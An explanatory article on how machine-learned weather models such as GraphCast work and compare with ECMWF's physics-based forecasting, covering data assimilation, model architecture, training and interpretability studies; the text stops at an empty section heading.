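# Machine-learned weather forecasting: how models such as GraphCast compare with physics-based prediction, and where forecasting remains hard

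## How is a weather forecast computed from the laws of physics?

Machine-learned weather forecasting uses neural networks trained on records of past weather. For decades, forecasts of the coming days came almost entirely from physics-based computer models, which take the present state of the atmosphere and step the equations of motion, heat and moisture forward in time. Meteorologists call this method numerical weather prediction (NWP). Since 2022, learned models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast have quickly caught up. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that they now match or beat physics-based models on most of the main accuracy scores. Researchers still dispute whether this advantage extends to extreme weather.

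Machine-learned forecasting relies heavily on the physics-based method. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) divides the traditional forecasting chain into four stages: observations, data assimilation, a physics-based forecast model, and post-processing with delivery to users. Pinnington works at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based forecasts are the usual standard of comparison. ECMWF also runs a learned model, the AIFS, which replaces the physics-based model in the third stage with a neural network and keeps the other three stages.

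### The atmosphere as a list of numbers

A computer can only store the weather at a finite number of places. A physics-based model therefore covers the globe with columns, divides each column into levels from the ground to the upper atmosphere, and stores the temperature, wind, humidity, and amounts of cloud and rain at each point. Together these values make up the state of the atmosphere at one moment.

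ECMWF's physics-based system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), uses a grid with points about 9 km apart horizontally on 137 vertical levels. ESiWACE, a European project on weather and climate computing, counts 6,599,680 columns in that grid, which makes about 904 million points. *Fifty years of Earth system modelling at ECMWF* (2025) reports that 51 simultaneous forecasts hold 452 billion values at any one time, so the state of a single forecast is nearly nine billion numbers, or roughly ten per point.

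Meteorologists often divide the atmosphere into levels by pressure instead of height. The surface where pressure has dropped to 500 hectopascals (about half its sea-level value) lies around 5.5 km up, lower in cold air and higher in warm air. They record its shape as geopotential, the energy needed to lift a kilogram of air from sea level to that surface. Dividing geopotential by the strength of gravity gives a height. The dips and bulges of the 500-hectopascal surface trace the large weather systems of the middle latitudes, so predicting its height is the classic test of a forecast.

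### Observations and the analysis

Nobody can measure all nine billion numbers in the model's state. ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day, of which about 60 million become available to the IFS after quality control, most of them from some 90 satellite instruments (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, *From space to forecast*). Even if each of those fixed a different number in the state, more than 99% of it would remain unknown. Many of the measurements are also indirect, since satellites record radiation and the system must infer temperature or humidity from it. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and ships measure the air directly but cover it thinly. In the UK Met Office's global system, satellites supply 90 to 95% of the observations, yet these conventional instruments account for about 20% of the impact on forecasts (Met Office, 2025).

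ECMWF's *Fact sheet* defines data assimilation as combining the latest observations with a short-range forecast that started from earlier ones. The forecast fills gaps in the observations. The result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of current conditions and the starting point of the next forecast.

A single temperature is enough to show the principle. Suppose the short forecast gives 15 °C for some town, with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer there reads 17 °C, with a typical error of 0.5 °C. The best compromise x minimises a penalty for straying from either:

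J(x) = (x − 15)² / 1² + (x − 17)² / 0.5²

The minimum lies at 16.6 °C, much closer to the thermometer, because the thermometer is the more trustworthy of the two.

ECMWF has solved the same kind of problem for the whole globe since 1997, using four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var. Here x stands for the entire state of the atmosphere at the start of a 12-hour window. One term of the penalty measures the distance from the previous forecast, and another measures the distance from all the observations in the window, each at the time it was made. The computer runs the forecast model through the window from a trial starting state, works out how to change that state to reduce the penalty, and repeats. Most of the search uses a simplified version of the model at coarser resolution to save computing time, according to ECMWF's *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF*.

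Because the search runs the model, the corrected state must evolve according to the equations, so a measurement of one quantity can correct another. For example, a series of humidity readings can improve the estimate of the wind that moved the moisture. Modigliani and colleagues note that without data assimilation, forecasts would decay until they were little better than the local climate average.

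### Stepping the equations forward

The forecast proper starts from the analysis. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, name the equations involved, all of them classical physics. Write u for the wind, ρ for density, p for pressure, T for temperature, and D/Dt for the rate of change that an observer drifting with the air would measure. Then, in simplified form:

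- Momentum: Du/Dt = −(1/ρ)∇p − 2Ω×u + g + F. Pressure differences, the Earth's rotation (Ω), gravity (g) and friction (F) accelerate the air.
- Mass: Dρ/Dt = −ρ∇·u. Air that spreads out gets thinner, and none appears or vanishes.
- Energy: cₚ DT/Dt = (1/ρ)Dp/Dt + Q. Compression warms the air, and so does heating (Q) from sunlight or condensing water vapour. The constant cₚ is the heat capacity of air.
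- The gas law: p = ρRT, which ties pressure, density and temperature together through the gas constant R.

A similar budget tracks water as vapour, cloud, rain and snow.

No formula gives the solution for a real atmosphere, mostly because of the D/Dt terms. The wind carries heat, moisture and itself along, so these terms contain products of unknowns. Adding two solutions therefore does not give a third, and the standard techniques for building a solution out of simple pieces fail. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that the momentum equation for an idealised fluid of constant density can break down, with speeds growing without bound in finite time. This settles the question of whether smooth solutions always exist, but it does not give forecasters a formula for the weather.

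So the computer approximates, replacing smooth variation with differences between neighbouring points and continuous time with steps of a few minutes. For example, a 10 m/s wind might blow towards a grid point from its neighbour 9 km upwind, where the air is 2 °C colder. In five minutes the air travels 3 km, a third of the distance, so the temperature at the point falls by about 0.7 °C. The model does similar calculations for every quantity at every point, then repeats them from the new state, reaching day 15 after thousands of steps.

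### What a grid cell cannot hold

A thunderstorm's rising core may be only a kilometre or two wide, too narrow for a model with a 9 km grid to simulate directly. The model still has to account for it, because it lifts heat and moisture through the full depth of the troposphere and can produce heavy rain. ECMWF's routine forecasts also assume that the pressure at each height balances the weight of the air above, which works for wide weather systems but fails inside a strong updraught.

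Models handle processes too small for the grid by parametrization, which estimates a process's average effect on a grid cell from the cell's own averages. For thunderstorms, the scheme checks whether air lifted from near the ground would be warmer than its surroundings and keep rising. If so, it estimates how much air rises, moves heat and moisture accordingly, and produces rain. The results enter the main equations through terms such as F and Q. Models also parametrize the effects of sunlight, turbulence near the ground and the drag of small mountains.

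These schemes are based on physics, but they also contain approximations that scientists keep revising. Until 2026 the IFS tended to keep rain from sea showers near the coast, while real showers drift inland. Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025) describe the fix in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (a cycle is a version of the IFS). The thunderstorm scheme now passes a large share of its rain to the cloud scheme, where the wind can carry it. European rainfall forecasts for June 2024 improved when checked against radar. The upgrade also made some forecasts worse. For example, a revised aerosol dataset raised errors in the height of the 50-hectopascal surface, far up in the stratosphere, by up to 15%.

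Parametrization is the least physical part of a physics-based model and the most obvious place for statistical methods to compete. ECMWF's 2025 history reports that, at land measuring sites, fairly simple empirical formulas still estimate how much heat and moisture the ground gives off better than physics-based schemes do, especially in extreme conditions.

The last stage, post-processing, corrects known errors in the model's output. Some errors are consistent across past forecasts, such as a valley that always comes out too warm, and a statistical correction can remove them. Rain is harder to correct because a model value is an average over a cell of some 80 square kilometres, where one village may get drenched while the next stays dry. ECMWF's ecPoint system uses decision trees to turn these averages into rainfall forecasts for single points. The trees depend on how the model behaves, so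 ECMWF recalibrates them for every new version, as it did for the 2026 upgrade described in its *Blog from May, 2026* (2026).

### Fifty-one forecasts instead of one

The analysis always contains errors, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors can grow into large ones within days. They grow faster in some weather situations than in others, and a single run does not show whether they will grow quickly in the current one.

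Weather services therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period from slightly different starting states. ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction began doing this in 1992. The differences between the forecasts should reflect the real uncertainty, so ECMWF derives them partly from parallel assimilations with slightly altered observations, and it also varies the parametrizations during the run. If 15 of 50 forecasts bring rain to a town on Thursday, the forecaster can estimate a 30% chance of rain. That estimate is reliable only if the spread of the ensemble matches its typical error. Before 2026, ECMWF's ensemble was too spread out in surface winds and produced spurious extremes. The new cycle cut that spread by 15%.

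ECMWF's ensemble, called ENS, has 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed member, the control. For many years ECMWF also ran a separate single forecast at higher resolution, HRES, and most published comparisons with learned models use HRES as the baseline. According to ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*, HRES once had a 9 km grid and the ensemble members an 18 km grid. The ensemble later moved to 9 km too, and HRES and the control became identical. In May 2026 ECMWF removed the duplicate and retired the name HRES, so the former HRES run is now the ENS control (ECMWF, 2026).

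### Reanalysis, and learning from it

Since forecasting systems improve almost every year, an archive of old analyses mixes changes in the weather with changes in the software. A reanalysis avoids this by assimilating decades of stored observations with one fixed system. The best known is ERA5, which ECMWF produces with a 2016 version of the IFS. ERA5 gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour from 1940 to a few days ago, on a 31 km grid with 137 levels, and most learned weather models have trained on it.

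ERA5 is a reconstruction, and its quality varies with the observations behind it. According to Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*, only surface observations were available for the early 1940s, mostly from the northern hemisphere. Large numbers of satellite observations begin at the end of the 1970s. ERA5 also underestimates sharp extremes. When the storm Egon crossed the Channel in January 2017, instruments recorded a gust of 40.6 m/s, while the strongest gust in ERA5 was 32.7 m/s. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that its successor, ERA6, which has a 14 km grid, reaches 38.7 m/s. They expect the first ERA6 data towards the end of 2027.

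A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear operation, such as turning negative values into zero. Without that operation, the layers together would amount to a single weighted sum. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless until the network is trained. In training, a program gives the network an example with a known answer, such as the ERA5 state at noon as input and the state at six in the evening as the answer. A loss function measures the mismatch as one number, often the average squared difference. The program uses calculus to find which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats this with other examples many thousands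 of times. Training resembles 4D-Var, which also reduces a penalty step by step, but 4D-Var adjusts the starting state and keeps the model fixed.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast's lead time is how far ahead it looks, counted from its starting moment. The usual score at a given lead time is the root-mean-square error, RMSE. For forecast values f and reference values v,

RMSE = √( Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − vᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ )

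where the weights w keep the crowded grid points near the poles from counting too much. ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements* sets them to the cosine of latitude when the reference is an analysis. When it is a set of observations, each one counts equally. Bias, or mean error, is the same kind of average without the squaring and the root, so errors of opposite sign cancel.

If temperature forecasts for four equally weighted towns are off by +1, −1, +3 and +1 °C, the bias is 4/4 = 1 °C too warm. The squared errors are 1, 1, 9 and 1, which average to 3, so the root-mean-square error (RMSE) is √3, or about 1.7 °C. The 3 °C error accounts for nine of the twelve units of squared error because squaring gives large errors more weight. Subtracting the 1 °C bias from every forecast, as post-processing might, changes the errors to 0, −2, +2 and 0. The RMSE drops to 1.4 °C, although the forecast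 contains no new information about the weather. Forecasters usually score an ensemble's whole spread of outcomes with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

The longest-running measure of forecast progress is the correlation between the predicted departures from normal in the 500-hectopascal height and those in the later analysis. Bauer and colleagues treat values above 60% as useful. By this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, with its vast and thinly observed oceans, lagged well behind those for the northern hemisphere until around 1999, when variational assimilation began to make full use of satellite data. In October 2012, physics-based models predicted Hurricane Sandy's unusual path eight days ahead.

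The learned models developed much faster. In Pinnington's timeline, a neural network with a coarse one-degree grid (about 110 km) was competitive with the American global model in February 2022, and GraphCast reached skill comparable to the IFS by the end of that year.

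## How does GraphCast turn two weather maps into a ten-day forecast?

GraphCast uses the current weather and the weather six hours ago to predict the weather six hours from now. To reach ten days ahead, a program runs it 40 times, feeding each prediction back in as input for the next run. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the model in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (*Science*, 2023).

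### What goes in

Each of the two maps covers the globe with 721 circles of latitude and 1,440 points on each circle, or 1,038,240 points in all, about 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has five numbers for conditions near the surface: the temperature two metres up, the eastward and northward wind ten metres up, the air pressure adjusted to sea level, and the rain and snow of the past six hours. Six more numbers give the temperature, the eastward, northward and vertical wind, the humidity, and the geopotential at each of 37 pressure levels, from 1,000 hectopascals near the ground to 1 hectopascal almost 50 km up. Each point therefore has 5 + 6 × 37 = 227 numbers, and a whole map has 235,680,480.

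GraphCast's input maps contain far fewer numbers than the nearly nine billion in one forecast of ECMWF's physics-based system. They leave out clouds, soil moisture, snow cover and sea temperature. GraphCast uses two maps partly because the earlier one adds some information that a single incomplete map lacks. In early experiments, two maps worked better than one, but a third did not help enough to justify the extra memory.

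The input also includes values that are known in advance. For the previous, current and target times, GraphCast receives the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, the time of day and the time of year. Five constants describe each place: whether it is land or sea, the height of the ground, and three numbers that encode latitude and longitude. Together with the two weather maps, this makes 474 numbers per point. Geopotential runs into the tens of thousands while humidity is a few thousandths, so the program first rescales every variable at every level to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

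On a high plateau, the 1,000-hectopascal pressure level lies below the ground, and ERA5 fills in artificial values there. GraphCast's input doesn't mark these values as artificial. Lam and colleagues suspect that this contributes to its weaker short-range forecasts over high terrain.

### From the grid to a mesh

A latitude-longitude grid wastes computation near the poles, where the meridians converge and the points crowd together. At 80° north, neighbouring points on the same circle of latitude are only about 5 km apart. GraphCast therefore does most of its computation on a different set of points, spread almost evenly over the globe.

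The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Each round adds a point at the middle of every edge, which splits each triangle into four, and then moves the new points outwards onto the sphere. After six rounds, the mesh has 40,962 points, about one for every 25 points of the original grid.

| Refinements | Points | Connections (one per direction) | Typical length of a connection |
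|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 60 | 7,000 km |
| 1 | 42 | 240 | 3,800 km |
| 2 | 162 | 960 | 1,900 km |
| 3 | 642 | 3,840 | 960 km |
| 4 | 2,562 | 15,360 | 480 km |
| 5 | 10,242 | 61,440 | 240 km |
| 6 | 40,962 | 245,760 | 120 km |

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by connections, called edges. GraphCast is named for its graph neural network, a neural network that computes on such a structure. Each node and edge holds a list of 512 numbers. Training determines what these numbers encode, and individually they have no obvious physical meaning.

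GraphCast's encoder moves the weather data from the grid to the mesh. A small network first turns the 474 inputs at each grid point into 512 numbers, using the same parameters at every point. Each mesh node then collects information from the grid points around it, about 40 on average. Every connection is labelled with its length and direction, so the network can treat air to the west differently from air to the south. *Atmospheric Transport Modeling of CO2 with Neural Networks* (2024) compares this stage to the regridding tools that meteorologists use to move data between grids, except that GraphCast learns its own version. The grid points also keep their own 512 numbers, which GraphCast uses again at the end of the step.

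### Sixteen rounds of message passing

Nodes affect one another through message passing. Suppose three places in a row, A, B and C, have temperatures of 10, 14 and 20 °C, and edges connect only neighbours. The message along each edge is the sender's temperature minus the receiver's, divided by ten, and each place adds its incoming messages to its own temperature. B receives −0.4 from A and +0.6 from C, so it rises to 14.2. A rises to 10.4 and C falls to 19.4.

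C has had no effect on A so far, because they share no edge. In the second round, C affects A through B. A receives a tenth of the difference between them, 14.2 − 10.4, or 0.38 °C. If C had started at 14 °C, B would have fallen to 13.6 °C in the first round, and A would have received only 0.32 °C in the second. So each round carries information one edge further.

This toy rule is a crude simulation of spreading heat. GraphCast uses the same scheme but replaces the fixed rule with two small neural networks, f and g. Write v for the 512 numbers at a node and e for those on an edge. One round is then:

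- m = f(e, v_sender, v_receiver), the message on each edge
- v_receiver ← v_receiver + g(v_receiver, Σm), where Σm adds up all the messages arriving at that node
- e ← e + m

Each of the 16 rounds has its own f and g. Within a round, GraphCast applies the same f to every edge and the same g to every node, so the same rules hold in Siberia and the South Pacific, much as physical laws do. The results differ from place to place because the numbers stored at each place differ, and those numbers can encode location and terrain. Sharing f and g across the globe also keeps the model small. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, and the layer sizes imply that about 29 million of them belong to these 16 rounds.

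If the mesh had only its shortest edges, 16 rounds would carry information roughly 1,900 km, which is less than it can travel through the real atmosphere in six hours. In that time, a strong jet stream of 100 m/s carries air more than 2,100 km, and the fastest large-scale pressure waves, at around 300 m/s, travel about 6,500 km.

GraphCast solves this by keeping the edges from every stage of the construction. The points of each coarser mesh are also points of the finer ones, so all seven sets of edges fit on the same 40,962 nodes. The result, which Lam and colleagues call a multi-mesh, has 327,660 edges, only a third more than the finest mesh alone.

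Those extra edges greatly shorten the routes between nodes. Each node added in a refinement sits at the middle of an edge from the previous mesh, so it connects directly to an older node. At most six such hops lead to one of the 12 original corners, three more reach any other corner, and another six reach any node on the globe. Any two nodes are therefore at most 15 hops apart, so 16 rounds are enough for any place to affect any other. With the short edges alone, two opposite corners would be 192 hops apart.

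To test whether the long edges matter, the DeepMind team trained a version without them. The full model did better on every variable, except in forecasts beyond five days at the 50-hectopascal level. The gap was largest for geopotential and sea-level pressure in the first five days, and without the long edges GraphCast no longer beat ECMWF's HRES forecast on geopotential at those lead times. Pressure responds quickly to distant disturbances, so one would expect these forecasts to get worse the most without long-range communication.

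### Back to the grid

The decoder transfers information from the mesh back to the grid. Each grid point lies inside one triangle of the finest mesh and receives messages from the triangle's three corners. A final small network combines these messages with the numbers the grid point kept from the encoder, so fine local detail does not have to pass through the much coarser mesh.

The output is 227 numbers per point, and they describe the change over the next six hours. The program multiplies each by the standard deviation of six-hour changes in that variable and adds the result to the current map:

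X̂(t + 6 h) = X(t) + Ŷ

For example, if six-hour temperature changes have a standard deviation of 3 °C, a network output of −0.5 means a drop of 1.5 °C. If the temperature is now 12 °C, the forecast is 10.5 °C. An output of zero everywhere would repeat the current weather, so the network only has to learn how the weather changes.

Lam and colleagues found small spurious ripples in GraphCast's forecasts, especially in geopotential, with wavelengths of about 100 km. They attribute the ripples, which seem to grow with lead time, to the transfers from grid to mesh and back.

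### What happens inside one step

Experiments on the model's internal numbers suggest that the 16 rounds don't work like 16 short time steps, each moving the weather forward by 22 minutes.

Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. They took the 512 numbers at each node after every round, used a trained linear map to convert them into the form the decoder expects, and ran the decoder. This produced the forecast GraphCast would have made if processing had stopped there. They compared its squared error with that of a persistence forecast, which assumes the weather will stay as it is.

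With no rounds, the encoder and decoder alone cut the squared error for most variables to about 30–70% of that of persistence, a forecast that assumes no change. The pattern of change they predicted had a correlation with the complete model's of 0.82 for the 500-hectopascal geopotential and 0.94 for the temperature near the ground. The temperature correlation is probably high because the input includes sunlight and much of the six-hour change is day turning into night. Part of this skill may come from the trained linear maps, since decoding the raw numbers without them gave much larger errors.

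The rounds then refine a rough six-hour forecast. Early rounds change the 500-hectopascal geopotential by up to 300 m²/s² (about 30 metres of height) in broad, smooth patterns. Late rounds change it by up to about 40 m²/s², in much finer patterns. The average scale of the corrections shrinks from a wavelength of roughly 3,000 km to under 600 km.

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a second, separately trained network to break the model's internal numbers down into recurring patterns called features. For each round, they picked the feature that best matched the positions of 205 tropical cyclones from 2018 and 2019. Through round 7, these features matched a storm's present position at least as well as its position six hours later. From round 8 onwards, they matched the later position better.

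A match alone does not prove that GraphCast uses the feature. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) amplified or weakened a cyclone feature partway through the calculation, and the predicted storm became stronger or weaker accordingly. They also found features that rise and fall with Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among the inputs. This is only a correlation, and a simple response to the season could produce much of it. Some other features reproduce the layout of the mesh and have little to do with the weather.

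### What the training rewards

The loss that GraphCast's training reduces is a weighted average of squared errors against ERA5:

L = average over start dates, lead times and grid points i of Σⱼ sⱼ wⱼ aᵢ (x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²

Here x̂ is the forecast, x is the ERA5 value, and j indexes the 227 combinations of variable and level. The three weights set how much each error counts.

The weight aᵢ is the area of the grid cell, and it does the same job as the latitude weights in the RMSE.

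The weight sⱼ is one divided by the variance of the variable's six-hour changes, which puts quantities with different units on a common scale. If the six-hour changes in geopotential at some level have a standard deviation of 300 m²/s², and those in humidity 0.0005, an error of half a standard deviation contributes 0.25 for either variable. Without this weight, geopotential would dominate the other variables simply because its numbers are larger.

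The weight wⱼ reflects a judgement about importance. For the six variables above the surface, it is proportional to pressure, which roughly follows the density of the air. An error at 1,000 hectopascals counts twice as much as an equal error at 500, and twenty times as much as one at 50. Each of these variables has weights that add up to 1 across all pressure levels. Temperature two metres above the ground also gets a weight of 1, while the two surface winds, sea-level pressure and precipitation get 0.1 each. All the weights add up to 7.4, and two-metre temperature accounts for more than 13% of that. The DeepMind team tuned the surface weights until the model did about equally well across variables.

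Under this weighting, data at 50 hectopascals and higher altitudes make up just 0.66% of the total weight, and GraphCast lost to HRES mostly in the stratosphere. In follow-up work, Lam and colleagues replaced sⱼ and wⱼ with a weight based on the size of HRES's own six-hour errors. Many high-altitude forecasts improved, and GraphCast kept its overall advantage. At least part of the weakness therefore came from the original weights.

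GraphCast's training loss includes no physical constraints, such as conservation of mass or energy, so a forecast that violated both would still score well if it were close to ERA5.

### From six hours to ten days

Write G for GraphCast, X₀ for the current map and X₋₁ for the one six hours earlier. The forecast unrolls like this:

- X̂₁ = G(X₀, X₋₁)
- X̂₂ = G(X̂₁, X₀)
- X̂₃ = G(X̂₂, X̂₁)

and so on to X̂₄₀, ten days ahead. Forecasters call this an autoregressive rollout. From the third step on, both weather maps in the input are GraphCast's own predictions. Only the sunlight, the calendar and the fixed geography still come from outside.

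A model trained only on single steps would always receive real ERA5 maps as inputs during training. In a rollout, its inputs contain the errors of earlier steps, so the maps it receives are unlike any it was trained on. A single-step loss also treats two equal errors alike, even if one would die out within a day and the other would grow into a misplaced storm.

The DeepMind team therefore trained the final model on rollouts of up to 12 steps, or three days. The training program runs the network 12 times in a row, compares all 12 predictions with ERA5, and averages the errors. It then works backwards through all 12 steps to find how each parameter affected the errors, including how the first step's output affected the twelfth prediction. A parameter change that slightly worsens the six-hour forecast can now reduce the average error if it improves the forecast for day three.

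The researchers compared versions of GraphCast trained on different numbers of forecast steps. Those trained on fewer steps tended to do better at short lead times and worse at long ones. Part of the long-range gain comes from blurring, because squared error favours blurry forecasts when the outcome is uncertain, and training on more steps encourages them. To isolate this effect, the researchers smoothed every version's forecasts with a filter fitted to minimise its error. The versions trained on more steps still had lower errors at long lead times, so smoothing did not explain all of their advantage.

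No single version was best at every range, and Lam and colleagues suggest combining several, each trained for different lead times. The 12-step model's loss was computed over only 12 steps, so the last 28 steps of its 40-step forecast go beyond its training.

### The training run

Rollouts are demanding to train on, since a 12-step example needs 12 runs of the network and enough memory to trace errors back through all of them. The team therefore left them until the end. Training began with 300,000 updates of the parameters, over 96% of the total, on single six-hour steps. The size of each update rose quickly over the first 1,000 and then shrank gradually to zero. Another 11,000 very small updates followed, starting with two-step rollouts and adding one step after every 1,000 updates until the rollouts were 12 steps long.

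Each update used 32 examples, one for each of 32 TPU v4 chips, Google's processors for neural networks. To fit a 12-step rollout into a chip's 32 gigabytes of memory, the program stored intermediate results at lower precision and recalculated some of them when needed. Training took about four weeks, or 896 chip-days. Beylich and colleagues estimate that this is roughly 30% more computing than Microsoft's learned weather model, Aurora, required, although Aurora has 1.3 billion parameters. GraphCast has far fewer parameters, but applies them repeatedly across hundreds of thousands of edges and, in the last phase of training, through up to 12 steps.

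The data were ERA5 maps at six-hour intervals. While designing the model, the researchers trained it on 1979 to 2015 and used 2016 and 2017 to choose between versions. They then froze the design, retrained on 1979 to 2017, and tested on 2018, which they had not used in design or training. They also trained three more versions, on data through the end of 2018, 2019 and 2020 respectively, to test on later years.

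### One learned step and one physical step

A physics-based model and GraphCast both predict the next state from the current one and then repeat. The steps themselves have little in common.

| | Physics-based model (ECMWF's IFS) | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a step | A few minutes | Six hours |
| Steps in a ten-day forecast | Thousands | 40 |
| Horizontal grid | About 9 km | About 28 km |
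| Vertical levels | 137 | 37 |
| Source of the rule | Equations of motion, heat and moisture, plus parametrizations | Parameters fitted to ERA5 |

A physics-based model takes short time steps because its approximations only hold over short times. In six hours, a 10 m/s wind brings in air from 216 km away, or 24 cells of a 9 km grid, so a simple difference between neighbouring cells would use the wrong air. Clouds and turbulence also change within minutes. The model therefore has to calculate many short steps to cover six hours.

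GraphCast predicts the weather in six-hour steps and skips the moments in between. Its code doesn't represent pressure forces or condensing droplets, so a single learned rule has to account for everything that happens within six hours, including thunderstorms that form and disappear between two maps. Skipping the moments in between is much of the reason a ten-day forecast takes under a minute on one chip. It also means that a forecast with maps for noon and 6 p.m. has none for 3 p.m. ERA5 has hourly data, so the six-hour step was a design choice. Lam and colleagues cite the difficulty of fitting more detailed data onto their hardware.

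GraphCast's forecasts still reproduce some physics, including geostrophic balance. In this balance, which holds approximately in large weather systems away from the equator, the force from pressure differences and the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancel out, so the wind blows mostly along lines of equal pressure. Beylich and colleagues found a very similar degree of balance in GraphCast's winds and in ERA5, once they had smoothed ERA5 to the same level of detail. Patterns wider than about 1,000 km were close to balance even in the output of the encoder and decoder alone. Smaller patterns started further from balance, and their imbalance fell by about 30% over the 16 rounds.

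## How can forty years of past weather be enough to learn from?

GraphCast was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 at six-hour intervals, which gives 56,980 maps of the global atmosphere with 235,680,480 numbers each. That looks like far too few examples. A model that predicted each number in the next map as a weighted sum of all the numbers in the current one would need 235,680,480 weights for every output. Infinitely many sets of weights would fit the 56,980 examples perfectly, and nearly all of them would predict new weather badly.

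Meteorologists also had a practical reason to doubt that data alone would ever be enough. They had already tried it.

### Waiting for the same weather twice

The simplest way to forecast from records is to find a past day whose weather closely resembles today's and predict that the weather will develop as it did then. Meteorologists call such a day an analogue. In a 1969 paper, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist who helped found chaos theory, searched for analogues in five years of twice-daily maps at three pressure levels, comparing maps from the same time of year in different years. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability* reports more than 400,000 pairs, with no truly good match among them. Even the closest pair differed by more than half as much as the average pair.

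A longer archive would barely improve the chance of finding a past weather map that closely matches today's. If, for example, the weather over a hemisphere varied in 45 independent ways, and two random maps had a one-in-five chance of agreeing closely on each, they would agree on all 45 about once in 5⁴⁵, or 3 × 10³¹, comparisons. In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that it would take around 10³⁰ years to find two matching maps of the northern hemisphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites that estimate as one reason the accuracy of learned models was surprising.

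The wait for a good match falls quickly as the area shrinks. If five independent patterns describe the weather over a region, finding a match takes only 5⁵, or about 3,000, comparisons. Van den Dool searched a 30-year archive that had no good match for the whole hemisphere, and usually found several good ones within a circle of about 900 km radius. Forecasts from these local matches beat persistence, which assumes the weather won't change. They soon lose accuracy, though, because a 20 m/s wind carries outside weather from the edge of the circle to its centre in about 12 hours.

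Because GraphCast predicts only six hours at a time, much of the information it needs about a place lies within a region of roughly this size.

### More examples than maps

Because GraphCast uses one rule at every node of its mesh, each node in each map is a training example. The archive has 56,980 global maps with 40,962 nodes each, which gives 2.3 billion examples. Many of them are near copies, since neighbouring nodes are only about 120 km apart. A more cautious count covers each global map with about 200 of van den Dool's circles, which gives around 11 million regional maps. Even these repeat some information, because the weather often changes little in six hours, but they still far outnumber the global maps.

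A model that pools experience across regions should sometimes predict weather that is new to a place but familiar elsewhere. In work that Messori and colleagues review, GraphCast and AIFS predicted the heavy rain in Dubai in April 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the highest value in the region's training data. This effect, termed translocation in that work, depends on the archive containing similar events somewhere.

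The numbers within a map are also far from independent. The temperature at one grid point is usually close to the temperature 28 km away, and pressure varies even more smoothly. As one measure of this redundancy, Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, report that compression could shrink a European archive of atmospheric composition 17-fold and keep 99% of its real information, which leaves under four bits per value. Part of that saving comes from the baseline's wasteful 64-bit format, so the 17-fold figure overstates how predictable neighbouring values are.

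A neural network also uses its examples differently from an analogue forecast. Suppose the archive has two cases of wind blowing towards a town from colder country:

- A 5 m/s wind blows across a temperature gradient of 1 °C per 100 km, and the town cools by 1.1 °C in six hours.
- A 10 m/s wind blows across a gradient of 2 °C per 100 km, and the town cools by 4.3 °C.

Today the wind is 10 m/s and the gradient is 1 °C per 100 km. An analogue forecast has to pick one of the two old cases, so it predicts either 1.1 or 4.3 °C of cooling. A formula that multiplies wind by gradient fits both cases and gives the correct 2.2 °C. Other formulas would also fit two cases, but thousands of cases rule out most of them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues draw the same distinction between analogue forecasting, which needs a past state close to each new one, and a network, which fits a smooth function that also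 applies between known states.

GraphCast predicts only the six-hour change, which probably makes this function easier to learn, but predicting the change isn't essential. Beylich and colleagues point out that Aurora predicts the full state and still forecasts well.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that the models succeed partly because the archive leaves so much out. Forecast errors grow fastest in small, quick motions such as single clouds, and the archive's six-hourly maps on a 28 km grid contain few of these. A network can learn the average effect of small motions on the larger weather without learning how they amplify errors. They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates weather with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained one network on the slow variables alone, at every tenth time step, and another of the same design on all the variables at every step.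 The network trained on less data predicted the slow variables with about a seventh of the other's error.

Real weather shows a similar trend. Huawei's learned model, *Pangu-Weather* (2022), has four separately trained versions with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that forecasts from the 24-hour version stay useful for 9.3 days, while those from the 1-hour version stay useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clean than the one with Lorenz 96, because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day and adds errors each time.

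Nobody has yet worked out a theory of how accuracy depends on the length of the archive. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) report in *GraphCast*, an early version of their *Science* paper, that a model trained on data up to 2015 forecast the weather of 2018 less accurately than one trained on data up to 2017. The two extra years may have helped because they added examples, or because they were closer to 2018 in climate and in conditions such as El Niño.

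### What the networks compress

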